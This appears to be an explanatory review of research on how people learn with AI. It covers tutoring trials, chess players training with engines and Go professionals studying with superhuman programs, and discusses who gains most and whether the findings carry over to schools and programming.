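| Chung and colleagues | 770 pupils in Taipei | AI tutor for all, adaptive order of problems for some | Beginners | Off |
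| Harrison and colleagues | English pupils of about 13 to 15 | Revision with an AI tutor | No clear difference by family disadvantage | Off |
| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | 2,379 American undergraduates | Assistant on the course website | Nobody; first-generation students may have lost more | Mixed (final grades) |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 Argentine adults | Assistant for a business task | Less educated people with AI; no clear difference without it | On, then off |
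| Anthropic | About 235,000 users | Coding agent | People who knew the problem well | On |

The studies define "stronger" differently. Northcutt and colleagues used a test score, Otis and colleagues business results, and Cruces and colleagues years of education. In the Medly trials, Harrison and colleagues compared pupils whose schools receive extra funding because of disadvantage with all other pupils. The effect was 0.28 SD for disadvantaged pupils and 0.35 SD for the others. The trials included few disadvantaged pupils, so their true gain could have been smaller or larger than that of the others.

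### What could explain the differences

#### Room to improve

Lack of room to improve may explain the weak results for the best maths students in StudentBench and the experienced pupils in Taipei, although Chung and colleagues excluded six students who already competed in Python nationally.

Comparing scores before and after a course is a misleading way to judge who gains most from AI, because people who start low usually improve most whatever they use. In a bar-exam experiment reported in *AI Cosmos*, 111 people studied with one of three versions of the same AI model. With an ordinary chatbot, the lower-scoring half improved by 21.8 percentage points and the higher-scoring half by 10.6. With the most structured version, they improved by 28.4 and 14.5 points. Most of the difference between the halves has nothing to do with the choice of tool. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the structured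 version added 6.6 points for the lower-scoring half and 3.9 for the higher-scoring half, a difference that chance could easily explain.

When weaker students gain more from tutoring, it can also be hard to tell whether tutoring helps them more or stronger students just have less room to improve. In *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026), the effect of tutoring rose by 1.87 percentage points for each SD decrease in a student's estimated mastery. The researchers say both explanations fit.

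A test can also be too hard. If every question is too advanced for a pupil who has just learned to add simple fractions, the test misses that progress, and d looks more positive than it is. The Sierra Leone test reduced this risk by including material from earlier years, and its scoring method allowed for the difficulty of each question. But no scoring method can measure progress on skills that the test doesn't cover. A ceiling on the test would have made the stronger pupils' gains look smaller, so it can't explain why their measured gains were larger.

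#### Chance

Most of these trials could detect a moderate average effect but not a difference in effects between groups. In Taipei, the effect was 0.249 SD smaller for pupils who already knew Python than for beginners, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if there were no real difference. The differences between groups in the trial by Yi and colleagues were even less certain.

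The Sierra Leone result is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers looked for differences by maths score, reading score, sex, age and grade, and testing five characteristics gives a fair chance of finding at least one apparent difference. But a slope that steep would arise by chance only about 2 times in 1,000, and multiplying that by five to allow for the five tests gives only 1 in 100. The Nigeria result is in the same direction. The other small trials disagree with each other, as one would expect if d were close to zero, or if it were moderate and each trial measured it badly.

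#### The kind of help

In the Taipei and StudentBench trials, where weaker learners seemed to gain more, the software adjusted the work to the learner. In Sierra Leone and Nigeria, the teacher gave the whole class the same opening prompt on a topic from that year's curriculum. A chatbot can adjust its explanations once the conversation starts, but a pupil who missed the previous year's material would still start on a topic she wasn't ready for. She might first need to learn what a fraction is, and she would have to know to ask.

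Gemini often answers with questions, which may have added to her difficulty. This would also explain why a roadmap helped beginners in Texas. But the evidence is indirect, because the trials differ in many other ways. To test the explanation, researchers would have to randomly assign pupils in the same schools to either a common starting prompt or one matched to their level.

Free use of an ordinary chatbot may be worst for those who know least. In a trial by Lehmann and colleagues, summarised by Walker and colleagues, students could use ChatGPT without restriction while they learned Python. On average they learned as much as students without it, but those with little prior knowledge fell further behind. In the Chinese homework data, however, the strongest pupils lost the most. A strong pupil who copies gives up more useful practice than a weak pupil who would have struggled with the exercise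 anyway.

#### Supervision

The two trials with the clearest advantage for stronger pupils, in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, both had a teacher in the room, who might be expected to notice and help weaker pupils when they got stuck. The StudentBench students worked with their AI tutors unsupervised. In Sierra Leone, supervision got pupils to use the chatbot for far longer than most pupils use voluntary software, but it did not make them gain equally.

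A teacher with thirty pupils in front of screens can't easily see who needs help. In a 2018 experiment by Holstein and colleagues, listed by Walker and colleagues, 286 American middle-school pupils worked on their own with tutoring software. Their eight teachers had access to glasses that showed in real time which pupils were struggling. The teachers gave struggling pupils more of their attention, and the gap in learning between pupils with high and low starting scores narrowed.

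## Chess players and their computers

Trials of AI tutors have lasted two school years at most, but chess players have trained with computers since 1977. Tournaments also regularly test their unassisted skill, because players may not use a computer during a game.

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating, a number that rises when a player wins and falls when she loses, by more if the result was unexpected. The average among rated players is about 1,500, with an SD of 300 to 350, according to Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*. A player rated D points above her opponent can expect this share of the points:

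1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With no difference in rating the share is 50 percent, and with a lead of 100 points it is 64 percent.

### What a chess machine offers a learner

The first home chess computer, the Chess Challenger, gave its owner an opponent at any hour. Before that, an ambitious player needed a willing opponent at least as strong as she was, who was easy to find in a city with a good club but hard to find in a village. Vladimir Kramnik, a Russian who was world champion in the 2000s, wrote that today's players have "strong sparring partners whenever you want to play", tools he did not have as a boy.

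Later programs, called engines, also score every move in a finished game. The usual unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of the value of a pawn. Suppose a player moves her knight in a level position. The engine shows that she is now 150 centipawns worse off, and that a bishop move would have kept the game level. It doesn't show why. Perhaps the knight was guarding a square that the enemy queen could reach four moves later. The player can find this out by playing through the engine's recommended moves, but only if she is good enough to recognise the problem when it appears.

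Modern chess engines don't explain their moves, but humans can rarely correct them. At his peak, Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history, could have expected to score about 12 points in 1,000 games against Stockfish 16, a free engine. Chatbots explain their answers in plain words, but the explanations are sometimes wrong.

### Opponents for players who had none

For about a decade, chess computers were available in the West but not in the Soviet Union. Worldwide sales reached 1.4 million in 1981, but the Soviet Union built no competitive model, and a Western embargo on electronics kept foreign ones out until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this delay as a natural experiment. If the computers helped, Western European players should have pulled ahead of Soviet players after 1977 and lost that lead once Soviet players could buy computers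 too.

Western and Soviet players' ratings moved in parallel until 1977. Western players then gained on Soviet players, and the difference faded after 1989. Gaessler and Piezunka had data on more than 500,000 tournament games by over 20,000 players. In the working-paper version of their study, access to chess computers raised a player's rating by about 11 Elo points, which increases the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 to 51.6 percent. Eleven points are 0.03 to 0.04 SD among all rated players, and somewhat more among tournament players, whose ratings are closer together. By Kraft's standards for school programmes, that would be a small effect.

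However, this is the effect of being able to buy a chess computer, because Gaessler and Piezunka did not know who owned one. A 1987 survey estimated that 1.5 million of West Germany's 9 million chess players had one. Most of them played only occasionally, so ownership was probably more common among tournament players. If half of the tournament players trained with a computer and the rest gained nothing, those who trained with one gained about 22 points.

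The calculation treats every player as a separate observation, but it compares only two regions. Any other change that favoured Western chess between 1977 and 1989 would look like an effect of computers. Ratings also measure only who beats whom, so Gaessler and Piezunka had an engine score 21 million moves. Players with access lost slightly fewer centipawns per move, but chance could explain the difference. In games between the two regions, players with access were 6 percentage points more likely to win. That is much more than an 11-point lead should produce, perhaps because players who met foreign opponents were not typical.

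People's moves improved more with White than with Black, which gives some support to the idea that computers caused the improvement. When early machines played White, which moves first, they always opened the same way, so people usually took White themselves and got more practice with it. Their moves improved by 0.71 centipawns with White and 0.38 with Black. Only the figure for White was clearly different from zero, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

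#### Who gained, and what they missed

A chess computer helped only players weaker than itself. The first models played at amateur level at best, while models from the 1990s could match grandmasters. Weaker players therefore benefited first, and stronger players benefited as the machines improved.

Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings grew by 7.1 points among Western players and by 14.8 points among Soviet players. Gaessler and Piezunka describe this as a levelling effect of chess computers, though the gap between strong and weak Western players still widened. Their data contain no beginners. Tournaments usually required a minimum rating, and the lowest rating in the sample was about 1,800, which is well above average.

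Players with few human opponents gained most from computers. The benefit was about a quarter smaller in countries with one standard deviation more chess events per player, a rough measure of how easy it was to find a game. Players with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, which suggests that they had been using some tournaments for practice and now practised at home.

A computer was not a perfect substitute for a person because it did not get tired or lose concentration. Its owner rarely had the chance to punish a sudden bad mistake, which is part of beating human opponents. Gaessler and Piezunka counted a move as a blunder if it was among the worst tenth of all moves. They then estimated how a blunder by the opponent changed a player's chance of winning:

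| Change in chance of winning, in percentage points | Without computers in the region | With computers in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent did not blunder | baseline | +7.7 |
| Opponent blundered | +32.4 | +37.3 |

An opponent's blunder was worth 32.4 points to players without access to chess computers and 29.6 to players with it. Chance would produce a difference at least this large, though small, about 3 times in 100. A simpler explanation than missing practice against people may be that players with access already won more often, so they had fewer games left for a blunder to turn in their favour. Even in games with a blunder, they won more often than players without access, so training with machines had not made them worse at beating people.

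In *Mastering the Game*, a summary of the research published in INSEAD Knowledge by Piezunka's business school, Piezunka advises combining AI training with human practice. The working paper also suggests that a machine might teach better if it occasionally blundered on purpose.

### Feedback on 400,000 online games

Chess computers of the 1980s mainly gave people an opponent, but players today can also have every move checked for free. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024, since revised) studied how people use this feedback on Lichess, a non-profit chess website with more than 90 million games a month. After a game, a player can ask the chess program Stockfish to score every move and show better ones. Lichess shows which games have been analysed but not who requested the analysis. The study therefore covers only games against bots, programs with their own accounts, because the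 human player almost certainly made the request.

The study covered 403,010 games by 52,251 people, following each person for up to 50 games. Players asked for feedback on 15 percent of games. They did so after about 21 percent of wins but only 11 percent of losses, although a loss is more likely to contain a mistake worth finding. With each standard deviation increase in rating, the odds that a player analysed a lost game rose by about 23 percent, while the odds for a won game hardly changed. Similarly, better-prepared students in the trial by Yi and colleagues were more likely to check a chatbot's answers.

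Riedl and Bogert then measured how closely people's moves in later games matched the engine's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 88 and the SD 6.5. They compared each player with herself at other times, so a fixed talent for chess could not distort the result:

| Change in later accuracy for each game analysed earlier | Simple comparison | After correcting for who seeks feedback, and when |
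|---|---|---|
| All games | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lost games | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Won games | −0.05 | 0.00 |

In the simple comparison, feedback on losses helped players and feedback on wins hurt them. Analysing twenty losses would add about one point of accuracy, or 0.15 SD. Riedl and Bogert presented these as effects of the feedback in the abstract of an earlier version, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, and concluded that using AI correctly seems to be a skill in itself.

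Riedl and Bogert changed their minds after looking more closely at motivation, since a player who is keen this month may analyse more losses but would improve anyway. To separate feedback from keenness, they used two factors chosen to change how much feedback players sought without otherwise affecting how well they played. One was whether the player had used the analysis feature before, since people can't ask for feedback they don't know about. The other was how many games other people analysed that day, which falls when the website's servers have trouble. After this correction, feedback had no effect of its own, and they conclude that motivated players would have learned just as much without it.

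The correction is only as good as these two measures, and the first is doubtful. Keen players probably discover the feature sooner, so knowing about it is a sign of motivation. The study could also easily have missed a small benefit from studying many losses over several years. Players took 53 days on average to play 50 games, and at 15 percent they would have analysed seven or eight of them. The learning estimates come from the 8,304 players who analysed some of their games but not all. The study is good evidence that simply comparing users with non-users exaggerates the effect of feedback, but weaker evidence that feedback is useless.

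#### The gap and the variety of play

In a separate analysis, Riedl and Bogert estimated the gain per analysed game for weaker and stronger players. It was 0.021 points of accuracy for the lower half and 0.037 for the upper half, so they conclude that access to AI widens the gap. These figures are not corrected for motivation. If feedback has no effect of its own, it can't have widened the gap, and the stronger players would have pulled ahead anyway. The estimates also depend a good deal on the method, since both halves gained here but the simple comparison found no average gain.

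The chess computers of the 1980s helped weaker players most, whereas feedback on Lichess was associated with larger gains for stronger players. These results are compatible because strong players gained little from early computers that were too weak to challenge them, while later engines could beat everybody. Learning from feedback also takes more initiative than learning from a game, because players must choose to review their losses, whereas any opponent forces them to think about the next move.

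Riedl and Bogert also examined whether engines make people play alike. They sorted games by opening, the first moves of a game, such as the Sicilian Defence, and calculated a daily score for how varied the openings on Lichess were. Between late 2020 and mid-2023 the website had 42 major updates, 24 of which had release notes that mentioned "analysis". In the 15 days after those 24 updates, variety fell by 0.14 SD of its usual daily level. It rose by 0.19 SD after the other 18 and hardly changed after randomly chosen dates.

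This is too weak to prove that AI feedback reduces variety, though Riedl and Bogert treat it as proof. A release note that mentions analysis may describe a change few players noticed, and a fall this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 100 even if the updates had no effect. Players' own histories also suggest that feedback reduces variety, because those who had analysed more games were slightly more likely to repeat an opening, and the link was stronger among better players. Some of the lost variety may be progress, since people who stop playing bad openings will also play more alike, and Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out.

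### Four decades of elite play

Bilalić and colleagues looked for the effect of chess engines on elite players. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the 20 best under age 20 and the 20 best over 65. They compared more than 11.6 million moves, half of them by the players' opponents, with Stockfish 16. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which elite players mostly know by heart.

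All three groups improved, but mostly gradually. Among the top 20, the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice rose by only about 2 percent from the mid-1990s to 2010. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best available engine, but any two things that both grow over 36 years will be correlated. The researchers tested for sudden changes in the trend and found one around 1999 for the juniors, who then kept improving, and none for the accuracy of the top 20.

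The new engines of the late 2010s, which learn by playing against themselves, had no visible effect on how well people played. Carlsen called the best-known of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, his "hero". He went unbeaten in 125 games between July 2018 and October 2020, but his most accurate play came earlier, around 2012 and 2013. The top players and the juniors played somewhat worse in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of shorter time limits and tournaments played from home during the pandemic.

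Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the new engines could add little because older ones already outplayed every human and the new ones were only slightly stronger. By contrast, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that professional Go players made clearly better moves soon after a program stronger than any human became public.

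#### Engines, databases and the internet

Strong chess engines arrived in the late 1990s, as home computers were becoming common. Databases on these computers let teenagers look up thousands of games that earlier generations had to find in books and magazines. The internet spread the databases further and let teenagers play people in other countries. Bilalić and colleagues can't separate the effects of engines, databases and the internet, and they call their evidence for the engines' influence largely circumstantial.

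Timing helps a little in separating the effect of chess computers from that of other changes. The machines sold in Western Europe before 1989 arrived before the internet, and chess software for ordinary computers mattered little until about 1993. The 11-point gain found by Gaessler and Piezunka is therefore mostly the effect of an artificial opponent on its own. The juniors' jump around 1999 came while all the other changes were happening. It can't be attributed to superhuman engines, because publicly available engines first matched the best humans between 2002 and 2006, though juniors, who were about 200 points weaker than the top players, did not need engines that strong.

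Some of the improvement at the top may also come from more people taking up serious chess. The best 20 of a million players will usually be stronger than the best 20 of a hundred thousand, even if everybody learns the same way as before.

### How many grandmasters, how young, and from where

The International Chess Federation (FIDE) gave the grandmaster title to 27 players in 1950 and to another 74 between 1951 and 1968. It has now awarded more than 2,100. This growth is a poor measure of how much chess engines improved players' skill, because the title is for life and the rules for earning it changed in 1970. Before then, players qualified mainly through a few championship events. They now need a rating of 2,500 and three very good tournament results, called norms, so more tournaments mean more chances to earn norms.

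The age at which players reach the title is a better guide. These are the players who held the record as youngest grandmaster from 1958 on:

| Year | Player | Country | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Bobby Fischer | United States | 15 years 6 months |
| 1991 | Judit Polgár | Hungary | 15 years 4 months |
| 1994 | Peter Leko | Hungary | 14 years 4 months |
| 1997 | Étienne Bacrot | France | 14 years 2 months |
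| 1997 | Ruslan Ponomariov | Ukraine | 14 years 0 months |
| 1999 | Bu Xiangzhi | China | 13 years 10 months |
| 2002 | Sergey Karjakin | Ukraine | 12 years 7 months |
| 2021 | Abhimanyu Mishra | United States | 12 years 4 months |

The record for youngest grandmaster stood for 33 years, fell by almost three years between 1991 and 2002, and has fallen by only about two months since. Most of the drop came before engines overtook the world's best players, so it was probably due more to home computers, databases, the internet and weaker engines than to superhuman ones. The record may also be close to a limit, since even a prodigy needs some years to learn the game and play the required tournaments.

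However, more children now come near the record. Nobody became a grandmaster before age 14 until 1999. Seven players did so from 1999 to 2014, and ten more from 2018 to 2026.

These 17 players come from ten countries. Four are from India, three from the United States, and two each from China and Uzbekistan. The first three holders of the record, in the 1950s, all played for the Soviet Union, which had long invested in chess. India had no grandmaster until 1988 and had more than 80 by the start of 2024. Carlsen, who earned the title at 13, grew up in Norway, a country with little chess history, and Bilalić and colleagues take his rise as a sign that location matters less now that knowledge spreads over the internet. India's rise can't be credited to software alone, because the country also has a very large population and was inspired by a home-grown champion, Viswanathan Anand.

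Some countries have gained much less. At the start of 2024, Argentina had 23 grandmasters among about 14,000 players registered with FIDE, Algeria had three among about 6,400, and Angola had none among about 1,900. An Angolan teenager can download the same Stockfish as a Norwegian one, but to earn a grandmaster norm she normally has to play at least nine games in one tournament. A third of her opponents must be grandmasters, and they must include players from at least two foreign countries. If no such tournament takes place nearby, she has to travel, usually more than once. Women also remain rare among grandmasters, making up only 44 of roughly 2,000 in 2025.

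#### Reaching the top without a coach

A chess engine can do some of a coach's work, especially finding mistakes. It can't easily identify which of a player's mistakes matters most, explain the idea behind a better move, or detect that she has stopped practising. Lichess players chose to analyse their wins more often than their losses, a habit a coach would probably correct.

No study here counts how many grandmasters learned without a coach. Gaessler and Piezunka recorded how many events each country held, and Bilalić and colleagues recorded ratings, ages and moves, but neither study recorded who had a coach. Carlsen, the best-known example of a player from outside the traditional chess powers, trained as a boy with the Norwegian grandmaster Simen Agdestein, so his case doesn't settle the question. Players without strong clubs nearby can now find good opponents and learn which of their moves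 were bad, but it is unknown whether many could become grandmasters with an engine as their only teacher.

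## Go players after AlphaGo, and how far games resemble other skills

Strong programs arrived much more suddenly in Go than in chess. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. Go programs were far weaker than professionals until Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Google did not release AlphaGo, but a public program called Leela began using similar methods in February 2017, and Leela Zero followed in October. Professionals could then study at home with a program stronger than any human.

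### Better moves in the opening

Choi and colleagues published the final version of their study of professionals in 2025. They used Leela Zero to score 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019. Leela Zero estimates a player's chance of winning after any move. If its top-rated move would give her a 52 percent chance and the move she plays gives her 49 percent, her move scores −3. Her score for the game is the average over her first 15 moves, and a score of 0 would mean she always did as well as the program.

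Professionals scored −2.47 on average before February 2017 and 0.756 points higher afterwards, which closed about 30 percent of the gap to the program. Moves that cut a player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more became about a third less common. Scores for single games had a standard deviation (SD) of 1.07 points, so the gain was about 0.7 SD. The gain applies only to the opening, which professionals can prepare at home, but they may not use a program during a tournament game, so it is a gain in unassisted skill.

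Choi and colleagues had no clean comparison group, because they had no records of who studied with a program and every professional could have done so. Their evidence that AI caused the gain is indirect. Scores had barely risen before Leela's release and then climbed about 17 times as fast. Players also chose the program's top-ranked move more often. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted far less interest. Crazy Stone, an older and much weaker program, brought no improvement after its 2015 release. Gaessler and Piezunka found that weak chess computers did help tournament players, but Go professionals already had far better opponents than Crazy Stone.

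Leela Zero could have overrated players who had learned to imitate it, but researchers who used another program, KataGo, found a similar rise after 2016.

#### Younger players

Professionals younger than 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger people distrust algorithms less and are more comfortable with new technology. Younger players may also have more time to study. The improvement teenagers would make anyway can't easily explain the result, because the two age groups' scores had moved in parallel before Leela's release.

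The improvement also seems to have helped younger players win. Their share of wins against older players rose from 53.1 percent in 2015–16 to 58.5 percent in 2017–19. After adjusting for rank and other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate the rise at 2.4 percentage points and attribute about a fifth of it to better opening moves.

The younger players' extra gain was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game, but only 0.050 points over the first 180. Since the 180 moves include the first 30, these averages imply an extra gain of only about 0.02 points per move after move 30. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty of the opening, when the nearly empty board offers the most choices and players used to rely on convention. Preparation probably matters too, because players can study openings that will come up again, whereas later positions are usually new.

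### Watching AlphaGo and questioning Leela Zero

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals from 2014 to early 2020. For about 19 months between AlphaGo's victory and the release of Leela Zero, players could see only the moves AlphaGo had made, and their own moves hardly improved. Their moves improved markedly after Leela Zero came out.

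A player who watched AlphaGo ignore an obvious defensive move could only discuss the reason with colleagues. With Leela Zero, she could try the defensive move herself. The program might show her chance of winning fall from 55 to 48 percent and display the likely next moves. She could try other defences until she saw what AlphaGo had gained by playing elsewhere. Shin, Kim and Kim describe this as access to the AI's "reasoning processes", but the program shows only numbers and moves, and the player has to work out the reasoning herself.

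They checked their explanation by looking at players doing compulsory military service, who had little access to AI programs. These players did not improve after Leela Zero's release. But soldiers could play in a tournament at most once a month, so they also missed practice and contact with other professionals. The comparison supports the explanation but does not isolate the effect of the program.

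The improvement came in each player's first 50 moves. In moves 51 to 140, the gap between people and the program was about the same as before AlphaGo.

### Weaker and stronger professionals

Players at every level improved, and Choi and colleagues found that weaker professionals improved most. However, in *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025), the same four researchers found that the strongest players made the most use of what AI had discovered. The researchers analysed corner patterns in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. These patterns are standard opening exchanges that players have refined over centuries, and the study defined each as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The table compares the strongest tenth of professionals with the weakest fifth (first row) or the weakest tenth (other rows).

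| | Weaker professionals | Stronger professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Largest improvement in opening moves, as a share of the earlier distance from the program | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| Share of their corner patterns that were among the ten most common of 2021, in 2003 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| The same share in 2021 | 52.6% | 66.8% |

The first row understates how much more the weaker players gained. They started further from the program, so a similar percentage improvement was worth more points to them. Strong players had less room to improve because nobody can score above 0.

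The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Suppose a weaker professional has a habitual corner move that loses 6 points, while a stronger one's habit loses 3. Both look up the program's choice and switch to moves that lose 2. The weaker player gains 4 points and the stronger one gains 1, and neither needs to know why the new move is better. But if an opponent leaves the expected pattern, each has to work out what the new stones were for. A stronger player is more likely to work this out, so she can use new patterns more often.

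This matches the researchers' explanation that top players can better understand the purpose of moves that the AI "does not explain". They also suggest that top players had nobody better to learn from until the programs arrived. But they measured which patterns players used, and a player can repeat a pattern without understanding it. The strongest players may also have spent more hours with the programs, or played each other more often and adopted the same popular patterns.

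### New moves and less variety

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to rate 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players were also trying new moves as they improved. After AI arrived, it took fewer moves for a game to differ from every earlier game on record.

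Novel moves also improved. Before AI, the first novel move in a game was on average about 0.6 points worse than other moves, but afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse. Each game has only one such move among the 60 that the researchers examined, so better novel moves can directly explain very little of the overall improvement. Players' wider exploration may still have helped them, for example by leading them to drop bad habits.

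Shin, Kim and colleagues also tested whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. Moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's choice also improved. Players also got better in the middle of the opening, when the whole-board position was nearly always one that no one had recorded before.

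These tests rule out exact copying of whole games as the full explanation, but they can't rule out copying of smaller pieces, because a new position can still contain a familiar corner pattern. *The dual edges of AI* reports that the four most common corner patterns made up 8 to 13 percent of all uses before 2017 and up to 37 percent afterwards. The pattern that became the favourite had hardly ever appeared before. The chance that two corner patterns picked at random from the same year's games would match rose from about 1 in 200 before AI to about 1 in 20 after it.

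Play can therefore become both more novel and more uniform, because a move counts as novel only the first time someone plays it, and then everyone else can copy it. Players also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on later parts of the game, so some of the lost variety may have freed time for harder decisions. In chess, Riedl and Bogert likewise found that players with more AI feedback varied their openings less.

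*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. Beheim attributes much of the long-run change to the number of players and how they were connected. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) adds that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s, and it cautions against attributing the decline since then to AI alone.

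Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Beheim used a game's first two moves, which usually go to one of a few points near the corners, so they had much less room to change than eight-move patterns. The concentration of eight-move patterns had also been stable from 2003 until it jumped in 2017, which a slow change in how players were connected is unlikely to explain.

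Even before AI, Go players sometimes copied a stronger player's judgment of a move without an explanation. Beheim's example is a popular eighth move that professionals abandoned soon after Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised it in 1996.

#### More complicated positions

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied a different change in style. They measured how strongly the fights on a board depend on one another. For each position, they added a stone at a random point, had KataGo estimate how it changed who would end up controlling each area, and repeated this many times. If the estimates for two groups of stones regularly changed together, the researchers linked the groups. A position with many strong links has high "tension", because one move can affect several fights.

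Since 2016, professionals have kept tension higher than their predecessors did, close to the level of Leela Zero. The rise began around 2008, when much weaker programs were improving, so superhuman AI can't be its only cause. High tension is not in itself a sign of skill, since beginners' games have more of it than experts' games, and random moves produce even more.

Cerioli and colleagues also found that in balanced positions, people made errors steadily more often through the late middle game, while engines' error rates stayed low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the engines do. This fits Shin, Kim and Kim's finding that improvement faded after the opening.

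### How professionals train in 2026

Before AI, professionals learned from books and old games, and discussed their mistakes with each other after a match. Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who now leads the world rankings, told an interviewer in 2021 that AI programs had made these discussions "almost meaningless". Choi and colleagues report that he reviews the moves a program suggests and uses it to predict how opponents will open.

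Professionals now train with KataGo every day, according to dig.watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. Michelle Kim's 2026 MIT Technology Review article, *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think*, describes players trying to reproduce the program's moves even when its thinking "remains mysterious to them". Lee Sedol, who retired three years after losing to AlphaGo, regrets the change and says in the article that copying moves from an answer key is "no longer art".

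Shin Jin-seo's moves match the AI's choice more than 37 percent of the time, according to dig.watch, but that figure means little without a comparison. In the data from 1950 to 2021, about 40 percent of professionals' early moves matched KataGo's first choice, though the share depends on which moves researchers count and how long the program analyzes each position.

Strong players may also do more than copy the program's moves. An experienced amateur commented on Henrik Karlsson's website that casual players look for the moments when their chance of winning drops and then copy the suggested move, whereas strong players explore many continuations and compare them with positions they know. This is one person's impression, but it matches the explanation in *The dual edges of AI* for why top players get more from the programs.

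In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which is roughly equal to one extra move at the start (Lantz, *go lives*). He lost the first game and won the other two. According to Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, no professional had beaten KataGo in an official game before, even with a handicap. Shin said that he had not beaten the AI but was sure he had narrowed the gap (Busan Ilbo, 2026).

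Three games aren't enough to tell how much of the gap professionals have closed, because nobody has comparable results for the champions of 2015. Lee Sedol does compare the distance between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth. Jang Min-kwon (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper Financial News that Lee attributes the difference to learning from AI, and believes that the better people understand AI, the faster it improves their ability.

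### Where school and programming differ

Professional Go players have become better at playing unassisted while studying with AI for years. No trial in a school or workplace has yet tested whether people's unassisted skill improves over years of using AI. Whether pupils and programmers can expect the same gains depends on how closely their situation resembles a professional player's.

#### Performing without the machine

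Go professionals don't benefit from letting AI replace their own effort. They can let KataGo choose all their practice moves, but they have to play their matches without it, and their income depends on the results. By contrast, pupils who copy homework get better homework marks, and programmers who let an agent write the code have done what their employers asked and can keep using the agent.

Schools can copy part of a Go professional's situation by holding exams without AI, but that is not enough by itself. The Chinese pupils whose homework marks rose and exam scores fell were already sitting closed-book exams every month. Professionals also chose Go, have spent years learning how to practise, and quickly find out in tournaments whether their preparation worked. Other learners would probably also benefit from frequent tests without AI, on material they have just practised and with results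 they care about.

#### Exact feedback

KataGo can score every legal move more accurately than any person can. School algebra comes close, because software can check whether x = 6 solves an equation. Programmers can run tests to see whether their code gives the right results, but the tests don't measure how easily colleagues will understand it next year. No one can score each sentence of a history essay the way KataGo scores moves. A language model can comment on the essay, but the pupil has to judge whether the comments are right.

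Even exact feedback may add little, as Riedl and Bogert's study of Lichess players suggests.

Go players also improved mainly in the opening, where they can prepare for positions that will recur. The nearest equivalents are standard procedures in school, such as clearing a bracket in algebra, and common tasks in programming, such as reading a file. If the pattern holds for school and programming, AI should help more with these than with unfamiliar problems, but this is a guess because the Go studies tested only Go.

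#### Verdicts and reasons

Go programs, like chess engines, evaluate moves but leave players to work out the reasons. A language model's explanation should help beginners who can't interpret a numerical evaluation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that newer models can also explain their own actions in English and suggests that this might speed up human learning.

However, professionals may have learned partly because they had to work out the reasons for the program's moves themselves. Testing five continuations to find out why a move fails is a desirable difficulty, and a ready-made explanation removes it. The explanation may also be wrong about why the engine rates the move above others.

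Being able to question the AI seems more likely to carry over from Go to other skills than the form of its answers. Go players hardly improved by watching AlphaGo, but they improved when they could try their own ideas on Leela Zero. Similarly, a programming student may learn more by changing a line of the AI's code, predicting the result and running it than by reading the finished program.

#### Experts and beginners

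The weakest professionals in these studies are still experts. They know the standard patterns and can usually see that something has gone wrong, even if they can't say why. Gaessler and Piezunka's chess data contain no beginners either. The larger gains of weaker professionals are therefore not evidence that AI will help struggling pupils most. In Sierra Leone, schoolchildren with higher starting scores gained more from Gemini.

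The age results are also hard to apply to other skills. Choi and colleagues counted anyone aged 27 or over as older, and these players were still professionals who competed regularly, so the results are weak evidence about a 50-year-old accountant learning to program.

Shen and Tamkin's trial with mostly experienced programmers showed that expertise doesn't guarantee that people learn from AI. But those programmers had only 35 minutes, whereas a Go professional preparing for a tournament can spend weeks on an opening.
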